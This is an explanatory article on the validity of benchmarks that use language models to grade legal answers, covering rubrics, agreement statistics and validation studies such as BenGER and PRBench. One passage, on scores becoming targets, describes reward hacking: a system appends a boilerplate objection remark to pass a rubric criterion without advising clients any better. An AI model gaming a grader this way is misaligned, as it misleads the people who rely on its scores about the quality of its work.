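# Are AI-Graded Benchmarks for Legal Reasoning Valid?

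## How a model grades a legal answer

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal tasks that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Some tasks have a single right answer that a short program can check, but most of what lawyers write does not. A memo, draft contract or exam essay applies the law to facts in free prose, and two good lawyers will write it differently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade such work, notes that no answer key can list every acceptable version. Someone has to read and mark each answer, and since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have used a large language model, the same kind of AI that wrote the answer, to do this.

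A language model that grades legal answers is a model grader (also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder" in research papers). A lawyer, examiner or law professor who grades them is an expert grader.

Cost explains much of the switch to AI grading. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written answers to 30 tasks typical of large US law firms. The roughly 3,000 assessments took 242 hours, which the team valued at about $48,500, although lawyers donated a good part of the time. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 2,541 open questions from Swiss law exams, which makes nearly 89,000 answers if every model answers every question. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took 4.7 minutes to score an answer. At that pace, grading the *LEXam* answers would take around 7,000 hours, and each new model would add about 200. This is only an order-of-magnitude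 estimate, because exam answers differ from law-firm memos.

Grading with a model removes most of the cost of human grading, but a harder problem remains. As Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *There is no free benchmark*, lawyers have no accepted measure of what makes a contract good, and how persuasive a brief is may depend on the judge who reads it. A person therefore has to decide what makes an answer good before a model can grade it.

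### From answer keys to open-ended work

Early legal benchmarks avoided the difficulty by choosing questions that had an answer key. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) assembled 162 tasks with the help of lawyers, and 112 of them require a choice between two labels. In one, the model must decide whether a contract clause gives a party the right to audit the other side's books. The stored answer is "Yes", and a program checks whether the model's output matches it exactly. The check is inexpensive and gives the same result every time. It works only where the law is clear, and *LegalBench* acknowledges that it does not cover questions on which "reasonable minds may differ".

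A few of the tasks called for a written explanation, so someone with legal training graded three models' explanations by hand, using a guide to the inferences each one needed. One of the team's examples is the sale of a bicycle, which falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, the US rules on the sale of goods. An answer that correctly states this conclusion but never says that a bicycle is a "good" contains no analysis, yet exact matching on the conclusion would give it full marks.

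Models now do well on tests in this format. On 1 October 2026, the top model on the *LegalBench* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a model-testing company, scored 88.56%, and another 37 models were within 4.5 points of it. Differences this small are a weak basis for choosing between models.

Questions with fixed answers also seem to measure a different skill from open-ended ones. Nagl cites an experiment by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz in which access to GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but not at all on essays. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) similarly argues that choosing among given options hardly reveals whether a model can build a coherent legal argument.

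Researchers first tried to grade prose with metrics such as ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. These metrics work poorly in law, where "the buyer may terminate" and "the buyer may not terminate" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. According to Nagl, ROUGE scores for legal summaries had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with experts' scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

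Models now mostly grade legal answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a particular task must contain or avoid. The grader usually marks each item, called a criterion, as pass or fail. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria, and *LexRubric* (2026) has 649 Chinese tasks with 12,337 criteria. The Legal Agent Benchmark (May 2026), from the legal AI company Harvey, has more than 75,000.

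### One grading call, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a café chain buys its coffee under a contract. Clause 9 allows either side to terminate for a serious breach if the other side has not put it right within 30 days of written notice. Clause 14 requires notices to be sent by registered post. After a string of late deliveries, the chain complains by e-mail on 1 March and declares the contract over on 20 March. It wants to know whether the termination is valid.

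The system under test receives this question (the task) together with the contract and the e-mails (the documents), and writes a one-page memo (the answer). Before anyone saw an answer, a lawyer wrote a rubric of four criteria. The model grader now receives the question, the memo, the rubric and a set of instructions, and returns a grading sheet:

| Criterion | Mark | Grader's reason |
|---|---|---|
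| States that clause 9 requires written notice and 30 days to put the breach right | Pass | Both requirements are in the first paragraph |
| Concludes that the termination came too early | Pass | The memo counts 19 days |
| Points out that under clause 14 an e-mail may not count as notice at all | Fail | No mention of clause 14 |
| Warns that terminating early may itself be a breach by the client | Pass | The memo has a line that the supplier "could take issue" with the termination |

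Three of four criteria pass, so the memo scores 75%.

Real benchmarks follow the same outline but differ in the details. *Magis-Bench* (2026), built on Brazilian exams for judges, gives the grader the question, the official rubric and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. The grader returns a mark from 0 to 10 with a brief justification. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to contain everything a grader needs to apply it. The third criterion above meets this requirement because a grader can apply it without opening the contract or knowing any law about notices. Most of the legal judgement has gone into the rubric, so the model's task is closer to careful reading.

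The grading instructions need work too. For LEXam, two team members with doctoral-level legal training drafted the grading prompt and revised it during a pilot study until they were satisfied with the marks. A key problem was how heavily to penalise mistakes. In the final prompt, they told the grader to deduct points for specifically legal faults, such as invented statutory citations.

Then comes aggregation, the step from single marks to a published score, and there is more room for choice here than one might expect. The criterion pass rate is the share of all criteria, across all tasks, that a system's answers satisfy. The café memo adds three passes out of four to it. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which every criterion passes, and to that the memo adds nothing. (Harvey's benchmark uses the all-pass rule.)

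Criteria can also carry weights. In PRBench, the weights range from −10 to +10, with negative weights for things a good answer should not contain. Suppose the four café criteria are worth 6, 10, 8 and 4 points, and the memo earns 20 of the 28, or 71%. If the lawyer had added a criterion worth −8 for citing a nonexistent judgment, and the memo had cited one, its score would drop to 12 of 28, or 43%.

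Many benchmarks combine marks from several model graders. Magis-Bench averages the marks of four graders, while Fan and colleagues take the lowest of three, partly to limit the effect of generous marks from a grader in the same model family as the system being tested. Suppose a second grader marks the café memo as failing the fourth criterion. The average of the two graders' scores is then 62.5%, and the minimum is 50%. The same memo can score 50, 62.5, 71 or 75% depending on the rule, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

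### Three grading formats

The café memo was graded against a rubric, which is now the most common format in new legal benchmarks. Anyone can see which points the grader marked as failed and dispute them, but experts must first spend time writing the rubric. PRBench rubrics have 10 to 30 criteria. For PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, Nagl reports that each item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time.

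A grader can instead compare the new answer with a reference answer, an expert's solution to the same task, and mark how closely the two match in substance. LEXam uses this method, which suits exams because professors have often already written the solutions. *BenGER* (2026), a German benchmark, combines a reference solution with a general marking scheme. The grader scores ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to formalities, and a formula converts the total out of 100 to the German grade scale of 0 to 18. But a reference answer shows only one line of reasoning. A memo arguing that the supplier had accepted e-mail as notice by replying to it might be defensible and still be marked wrong because the reference answer doesn't mention that argument.

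In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. A statistical model then computes a ranking from many such choices, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Nobody has to define quality in advance. The café memo would receive a win or a loss against another memo instead of a score of 75%, and its author would not learn that clause 14 was missing. It is disputed whether lawyers and models judge better with rubrics or by comparing answers side by side, and JudgmentBench exists largely to test this.

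### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently graders give the same answer the same mark. If a model grades the café memo twenty times, passing the fourth criterion in twelve runs and failing it in eight, the score varies between 75% and 50% even though the memo hasn't changed. Benchmark designers can measure this inconsistency and reduce it. The BenGER team ran its grader three times on the same answers and compared it with five other models. The Magis-Bench team set its graders' "temperature" to zero, a setting that controls how much chance enters the output.

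Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure, in this case the quality of legal work. Nagl writes that "consistency is not validity". Suppose the fourth criterion passes all twenty times, but the memo says only that the supplier "could take issue" with the termination. Few supervising lawyers would accept that as a warning that the client may owe damages. The grader would be perfectly reliable, but it would have made the same mistake twenty times. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about human graders, who may agree because they all respond to surface features, such as length, that are only loosely tied to quality.

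The rubric can also be at fault. Suppose the memo also advises the café to stop paying its outstanding invoices. This could put the client in breach of contract, but no criterion covers it, so the score stays at 75%. Thomson Reuters (2026), a legal publisher that also sells AI tools, lists failures that pass/fail criteria can hide, such as citing a real authority that does not support the point, or naming the right doctrine and misapplying it. The company was promoting its own benchmark, CoCoBench, but the objection applies to any finite list of criteria.

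These two faults need different tests. If lawyers mark the memo with the same four criteria, their marks will reveal the grader's mistake on the fourth, but not the advice about the invoices, because they are using the same rubric. To catch that advice, a lawyer has to read the memo without the rubric and say whether it could go to the client.

The 75% is therefore a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about. Most exams are proxies too, and good proxies are useful, but they have limits. *LexRubric* cautions that a high score does not show that a model is safe for high-stakes legal decisions without human supervision.

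### When the score becomes a target

Researchers can check whether a proxy score tracks legal quality today by comparing the model grader's marks with those of experts. But the comparison covers only the answers included in it, so it cannot settle whether the score will still track quality after developers have spent months trying to raise it, as they have good reason to do. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) recommends its rubrics for this purpose, because the criteria that grade a system can also serve as reward signals for training it.

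The simplest way to do this is hill-climbing, which means changing a system step by step and keeping whatever raises the chosen score. Suppose a developer notices that memos often fail on clause 14 and adds a step in which the system checks how notices must be served. The memos improve and start to pass the third criterion. Suppose another developer notices that any remark about possible objections satisfies the fourth criterion, and has the system end every memo with one. More memos pass, but the clients are no better advised. Either change adds 25 points to a memo that had failed the relevant criterion. Training can exploit such a loophole without anyone noticing it, because the procedure strengthens whatever earns reward. When the reward goes up without the system doing the intended task any better, researchers call it reward hacking.

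## Testing a model grader against lawyers: the statistics, worked on German exam answers

A model grader's score is useful only if the grader marks roughly as a lawyer would. Researchers can test this by comparing its marks with lawyers' marks on the same answers, but the result depends a good deal on the statistic they use. The same marks can give both an agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.44.

### Pass or fail

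Raw agreement is the share of marks on which two graders agree. Suppose a lawyer and a model grader each mark the same 100 criteria:

| | Model grader: pass | Model grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer: pass | 85 | 5 |
| Lawyer: fail | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But both of them pass 90% of the criteria, and two graders who did that at random would also agree most of the time. They would both pass a criterion in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both fail it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

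κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The low kappa is fair here. The lawyer marked ten criteria as failed, and the model grader marked only five of those as failed. A grader that passed every criterion without reading the answer would also agree with the lawyer 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

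Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, complain that people who validate model graders still rely on raw agreement. They tested 21 model graders on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared in pairs. For every grader, raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 points above kappa, so "85% agreement" meant a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 in a two-way choice where each side wins half the time. The rest may come from ties, which the team left out of the raw figure but may have kept in for kappa.

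Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. If the lawyer and the model grader had each passed half the criteria, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one are therefore difficult to compare. Kappa also doesn't show whether the model grader tends to be too lenient or too strict. In the table it is too lenient five times and too strict five times, which leaves the overall pass rate unchanged. If all ten mistakes had been lenient, the pass rate would have risen by ten points.

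### Scores

Exam answers usually get a score, and ordinary kappa treats a near miss and a wide miss alike. Researchers therefore turn to Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are the two graders' scores for each answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it shows whether the graders put the answers in the same order. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, Σ|x − y| / n.

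Suppose a lawyer gives four memos 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and a lenient model grader gives them 60, 70, 80 and 90. Both correlations are a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error is 20, and with a pass mark of 50, the first memo passes when it should have failed. Now suppose another model grader gives all four memos 55. Its mean absolute error is only 10, although its marks don't show which memo is better. A validation study therefore needs both a correlation and an error measure.

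Lawyers disagree with one another too, so good studies have several of them mark each answer. Krippendorff's alpha summarises agreement in a group of any size:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between marks for the same answer, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale the usual formula squares the differences, so a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers alpha to correlations and kappa because it handles missing marks and different kinds of scale. But alpha is one number for the whole group, so a low value might come from one eccentric grader or from a vague rubric that confused everyone.

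The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC(2,1) = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(graders) + V(noise))

V stands for variance. V(graders) measures differences in strictness, so the ICC, unlike Pearson correlation, drops when one grader is consistently harsher than the others. ICC(2,1) describes a single grader. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k graders and divides the last two terms by k, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The ICC can mislead when the answers are all about equally good, because there is little real variation to detect and the value is low however careful the graders are.

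These measures often rise and fall together. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson correlation, kappa and alpha on the same data and found that they showed similar patterns but gave little insight into why models and people disagreed.

Agreement statistics such as kappa have no natural pass mark. A kappa of 0.60 is excellent if lawyers reach 0.50 among themselves and poor if they reach 0.90. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. It then computes z = (κ of the model grader − average κ of the humans) / standard deviation of the humans' κ, and checks whether z is between −1 and 1. The second step is more useful because it compares the model with people doing the same job.

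### Can the model grader replace a lawyer?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned that comparison into a formal test. Suppose three lawyers give a memo 60, 70 and 80 points, and the model grader gives it 72. The test leaves out one lawyer at a time and checks whether that lawyer's mark or the model's is closer to the other two lawyers' marks. When the lawyer who gave 60 is left out, the model wins, because 72 is clearly closer to 70 and 80 than 60 is. When the lawyer who gave 70 is left out, the lawyer wins narrowly, because 70 is exactly halfway between 60 and 80.

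The full procedure has six steps:

1. At least three experts and the model grader mark the same answers. Calderon and colleagues advise 50 to 100 answers, and 30 as a minimum for the standard version of the test.
2. Leave out one expert. For each answer, measure how far the model grader's mark is from the remaining experts' marks, and do the same for the expert who was left out. For scores, the distance is the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference). For pass/fail marks, count how many of the remaining experts gave the same mark.
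3. Compute the model grader's advantage probability, the share of answers on which it is at least as close as the left-out expert. Compute the expert's advantage probability in the same way. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model grader's advantage probability is significantly greater than the expert's minus a cost allowance, ε. With 30 or more answers this is a paired t-test, and with fewer it is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on ranked differences.
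5. Repeat this for every expert, then correct for the number of tests, since five tests give luck five chances. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. With five experts and the usual 5% target, the limits are 0.0044, 0.0088, 0.0131, 0.0175 and 0.0219. The last p-value in the list that meets its limit counts as a win, and so do all the smaller ones.
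6. The winning rate, ω, is the share of experts the model grader has beaten. It passes at 0.5 or more.

Step 4 includes the allowance ε because a model is so much cheaper than a human grader that it may be worth using even if it grades slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human graders are experts, 0.15 for skilled non-experts such as trained students and 0.1 for crowd workers. On their ten datasets, almost every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values make the test easiest to pass in expert fields, where human graders are expensive but mistakes may have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them, for example by the consequences of a mistake.

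The test rewards closeness to other graders, so a model that shares the experts' mistakes will do well on it. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader whose score always equalled the experts' average would win every comparison. They also warn that weak human graders are easier to beat, and ask researchers to publish how well the humans agreed.

Ties are another weakness, and an important one for rubrics. In one of their datasets, people gave the top mark 89% of the time, so a grader that always gave the top mark would have passed. A legal benchmark on which lawyers pass 90% of criteria has the same problem. To address this, they give rarer marks more weight.

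### Six model graders and 45 German exam answers

*BenGER*, published in May 2026, is one of the few legal benchmarks to report all of this, apart from Krippendorff's alpha. On its 100-point scale, 50 is the pass mark. For the validation, the team chose 15 newly written cases and took three solutions to each: one by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it, and the case's author marked it as well, for 180 reviews in total.

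The blind reviews came from a pool of five people. The team rates them at about the level of law students around their first state examination and therefore sets ε at 0.15. A model that beats them would be shown to be able to replace a well-trained student, but not a professor. The main model grader was GPT-5.4-mini, and five larger models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba marked the same solutions.

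The best-known results are a Pearson correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5.4-mini and the average blind reviewer, and a kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution passes. Both cover only the 30 solutions with a human author, 15 of them written with AI help. The figures for the 15 model-written solutions are worse on almost every measure:

| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the human reviewers | 30 human-written solutions | 15 model-written solutions |
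|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute error (points out of 100) | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference in score (model minus humans) | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Average advantage probability | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Winning rate ω, against the other blind reviewers | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Winning rate ω, against the case author's score | 0.60 | 0.00 |

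The average difference was almost zero, so GPT-5.4-mini was neither strict nor lenient overall. Its individual scores were still well off, with a mean absolute error of 2.7 points on the human-written solutions. The German scale runs from 0 to 18, and the lowest passing grade covers only 4 to 6.

The human reviewers also disagreed with one another. The highest and lowest blind scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, comparable to the spread that Clemens Hufeld found among German exam graders. The ICC was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. *BenGER* concludes from this that the model grader falls within the range of human disagreement. That is true, but comparing 10.8 with 23.9 makes the model look better than it should, because the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores is always larger than the scores' typical distance from their average.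 The alternative annotator test is fairer because it compares one grader with another.

Two of the six model graders, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, pass the test on the human-written solutions, both with ω = 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 0.40, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.20 and Qwen3.5-397B 0.00. None of the six passes on the model-written solutions, where Opus 4.7 scores 0.20 and the other five score 0.00.

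These figures come from two versions of the test. The main version uses the other blind reviewers' marks as the reference. The second, which Calderon and colleagues designed for cases with only one trusted expert, uses the case author's score and compares how close the model grader and the blind reviewers come to it. For the second version, the team used an ε of 0.20, which it calls stricter, although a larger ε makes the test easier. GPT-5.4-mini falls from 0.60 to 0.00 in both versions.

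### How firm is the pass?

With five reviewers, ω can move only in steps of 0.20. To see how much ω depends on the particular solutions, *BenGER* resampled them 500 times and repeated the test on each sample. For GPT-5.4-mini on human-written work, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95, though an appendix puts the lower end at 0.20. The data therefore fit a grader that beats about one reviewer in five or one that beats nearly all of them, and the pass mark of 0.5 is near the middle of that range. *BenGER* itself calls the pass a promising direction rather than an established result.

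The individual results are even more fragile. GPT-5.4-mini's p-values against the five reviewers were 0.0008, 0.0021, 0.0034, 0.0247 and 0.0444. All are below the conventional 0.05, but only the first three meet the corrected limits, so its ω is 3/5 = 0.60. When the team dropped two solutions that Opus 4.7 had failed to score, GPT-5.4-mini's ω rose to 0.80. Opus 4.7 narrowly passed. Its three smallest p-values were 0.0080, 0.0101 and 0.0128. The first two are above their limits, and all three count only because the third is just under its limit of 0.0131. If the third had been 0.0132, ω would have been 0.00.

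No reviewer had marked 30 solutions of either kind, so the team used the Wilcoxon test instead of a t-test, as Calderon and colleagues recommend. Apart from ties, each comparison is a win for the model grader (−1) or a loss (+1). Subtracting the allowance of 0.15 turns these into −1.15 and +0.85. The Wilcoxon test ranks results by size, ignoring their sign, so every win now outranks every loss, which makes the test lenient. A much smaller allowance would have the same effect on the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini was closer than one reviewer on only 10 of 21 solutions and still got a p-value of 0.044, while a t-test on the same counts gives about 0.33. With t-tests throughout, GPT-5.4-mini would have beaten none of the five reviewers after correction, even on human-written work.

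### Why the model-written answers matter most

The *BenGER* leaderboard ranks 12 AI systems, and all of their scores come from GPT-5.4-mini marking answers the systems wrote. The correlation of 0.76 and the pass at 0.60 describe how the grader marks answers written by people, so the right-hand column of the table is the relevant one for the leaderboard.

Part of the fall to 0.00 comes from the small sample. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, and with so few, even a good grader struggles to reach significance. On human-written work, GPT-5.4-mini beat one reviewer by being closer on 13 of 21 solutions (62%). On model-written work, it was closer than another reviewer on 6 of 9 (67%), but this did not count as a win.

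The average advantage probability is a better guide here, because a small sample makes it noisier but does not push it down. For GPT-5.4-mini it fell from 0.62 to 0.41. Compared with one reviewer, the model grader went from being closer on 13 of 19 solutions to 1 of 11. The humans still graded consistently, with an ICC of 0.69 on model-written solutions, slightly above the overall figure. So the decline looks real for this grader, though 15 solutions are too few to show how large it is.

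Opus 4.7's winning rate ω also fell, from 0.60 to 0.20, but its advantage probability, averaged over the five reviewers, was higher on model-written solutions (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.54). The lower winning rate may be purely an effect of the small sample. The team suggests re-scoring the whole leaderboard with Opus 4.7 as a future check, and these results are a good reason to do it.

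The scores for individual parts of the rubric give some idea of what goes wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers on whether the legal result is correct dropped from 0.76 to 0.62 on model-written solutions. It fell by at least as much on issue spotting, knowledge of doctrine and depth. These are the parts that need legal judgement. The team notes that fluent prose can hide a writer's failure to apply the rule to the facts. It also finds that graders and reviewers tend to disagree when a solution reaches its result by a different route from the reference solution.

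Some models also graded model-written solutions more leniently than human-written ones, which a correlation would not show. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 6.8 points above the blind reviewers and model-written ones 18.2 points above. For Qwen3.5-397B, the gap rose from 8.7 to 16.7 points.

The leaderboard doesn't need every score to be right, because it averages many of them and errors in both directions partly cancel. When the other five graders re-scored the systems' answers to the 15 new cases, their rankings of the 12 systems had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, at least for systems that are far apart (average scores ran from 38 for Llama 4 to 69 for Opus 4.7). But the level of the scores depends heavily on the grader. The share of answers that passed was 58% with Opus 4.7 as the grader and 88%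 with Qwen3.5-397B. Agreement among model graders is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

GPT-5.4-mini and the blind reviewers found fairly similar differences between groups of human-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini scored people who had AI help 15.7 points higher than people who worked alone (65.7 against 50.0, across 220 solutions). The blind reviewers, who saw 30 of those solutions, put the gap at 13.6 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 29.5.

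A grader's good performance on one set of answers doesn't reliably predict how it will do on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 model graders on several benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. A validation study therefore has to use the kind of answers that the grader will mark in practice.

### A test for small shares of a large job

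Few lawyers have time to mark 100 long answers, so studies tend to split the work, which leaves each person with too few answers for the winning rate to be informative. In an extreme case, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 human graders mark ten pairs each, found the winning rate uninformative and reported the advantage probability instead.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three researchers behind the original test, offers a way round this. The new test ignores who gave which mark. It repeatedly draws a random sample of answers and picks at least three human marks for each. It then replaces one of those marks with the model grader's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model grader passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with 95% confidence. The allowance varies in proportion to the humans'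 own disagreement, so nobody has to decide whether the human graders count as experts.

In simulations, where the researchers knew which grader was better, the new test decided correctly more often than the old one. On 20 real datasets, model graders passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 answers were often enough.

*BenGER* already has the right structure for this test, with three blind marks per solution, but it has only 15 model-written solutions and needs about 100. Three lawyers marking 100 answers each would need about 24 hours in total at 4.7 minutes per answer, the typical time in JudgmentBench. German exam solutions would take longer because they run to well over a thousand words, but the job would still be small compared with grading a whole benchmark by hand.

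## What validation studies in law have found

BenGER tested its model graders on German exam answers. Other teams have tested theirs on client questions, court judgments, contracts and procurement disputes, and the results vary widely. In one study, the model graders agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In another, the model grader gave 85 out of 100 to an exam paper that official examiners had marked at 8. Much of the variation seems to come from how much legal judgement the grading task left to the model.

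### Grading one point at a time

PRBench has the most favourable result. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three model graders mark each rubric criterion as met or not met in GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. At the benchmark's average of almost 18 criteria per task, each grader gave around 3,500 marks across the two models' answers.

The two experts had a kappa of 0.589 with each other. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The team also reported macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. The experts scored slightly higher on this measure, at 0.813 against 0.802 for GPT-4.1. The team chose o4-mini as the benchmark's grader because it cost less to run.

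GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore did about as well as a second expert would have, but that is a modest standard. If half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.589 means the experts disagreed on about one criterion in five, which is a lot given that the team had asked for criteria on which most readers would agree. PRBench also covers finance, and the published figures combine the two fields, so agreement on legal answers alone could be higher or lower. The figures also don't show whether o4-mini is too lenient or too strict.

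Another group of experts reviewed the rubrics and endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, well constructed and relevant, though this doesn't show whether the rubrics left anything out.

Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, took their rubrics from Korean court judgments. Their benchmark, LEGIT, has 24,406 civil and administrative cases. For each case, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the judgment down into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In one case, beneficiaries claimed an insurance payout after the insured person was found dead with a rice cake in their mouth. In the tree, the question of whether the death was an accident is below the main claim, and the question of whether choking caused it is one level further down. The system under test receives the facts and predicts the court's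 order, with reasons. It can earn 5 points for the right order, 2 for covering the issues in the judgment and 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them.

Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers marked answers to 44 of these problems. Krippendorff's alpha between the groups was 0.87, while five model graders from OpenAI and Google reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Lee and colleagues call the model grading reliable and comparable to that of lawyers. That is generous, because the marks for individual issues reveal a large bias:

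| Marks for 299 issues | Covered in the answer | Covered, with the court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, group 1 | 151 | 80 |
| Lawyers, group 2 | 127 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 231 | 152 |

GPT-4.1 mini marked almost twice as many conclusions as correct as either group of lawyers did. The full-size GPT-4.1 was even more lenient. Of the 148 issues the first group of lawyers marked as not covered, the second group agreed on 131, GPT-4.1 mini on 63 and GPT-4.1 on 45. According to Lee and colleagues, the models accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the right one.

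Alpha probably looks respectable despite this because half of the ten points depend on the court's order, which is easy to check. If every issue had the same weight, GPT-4.1 mini's leniency would add about 1.3 points to the average score. The best system on the benchmark scored only 5.71, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built the rubrics, so any mistake it made in reading a judgment could carry over into its grading, although the team checked the 300 test cases by hand.

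Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, started by asking four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. Most of them described checking an answer piece by piece against the contract. LeMAJ, which the legal AI company Robin AI developed with Amazon Web Services, imitates this. A model splits an answer about a contract into single points and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important points that are missing. Two scores follow:

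- Correctness = correct points / (correct + incorrect points)
- Relevance = the F1 score, which combines precision, correct / (correct + irrelevant), with recall, correct / (correct + missing)

An answer with six correct points, two irrelevant ones and two missing ones scores 1 for correctness and 0.75 for relevance. Grading uses the contract but requires no reference answer.

The team compared these scores with lawyers' ratings of whole answers. For relevance, the Pearson correlation was 0.37 on Robin AI's own contract questions and 0.35 on 170 answers to questions from LegalBench. For correctness, it was 0.26 and 0.70 respectively. Word-overlap metrics and an off-the-shelf grading tool never got above 0.25, so LeMAJ was the best method in the comparison, though three of its four correlations are weak.

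The gap between 0.26 and 0.70 may be due more to the answers than to the grader. Over 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, which left few errors to detect. The team added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. The shortage of errors also explains why LeMAJ matched the lawyers' correctness rating on 95% of Robin AI's questions but had a correlation of only 0.26.

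Splitting answers into points also helped the lawyers agree on correctness. Two reviewers agreed 77% of the time when they rated whole answers and 88% of the time when they marked single points. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. No grader can correlate strongly with relevance ratings on which the lawyers disagree so often.

Robin AI proposes that answers with high LeMAJ scores skip human review, which it estimates would save up to half of the reviewers' time on its own questions. This looks premature, given a correlation of 0.26 on correctness. The company would first need to know how many wrong answers would skip review.

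### High marks for failed exam papers

The least favourable result comes from Poland. Candidates for its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, sit an exam in which they draft a decision from the facts of a case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the 2025 exam. The official examiners failed all three. GPT-4o then marked the same papers, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis provided.

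In this table, each cell lists the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, in that order:

| Criterion (maximum marks) | Official examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the decision (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
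| Language and style (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

GPT-4o's totals were on average 63 points higher than the examiners', and legal provisions and facts account for 49 of those points. The average gap was about 2 points on language and style, which require the least legal knowledge. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between the papers. It scored the best and worst 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the examiners.

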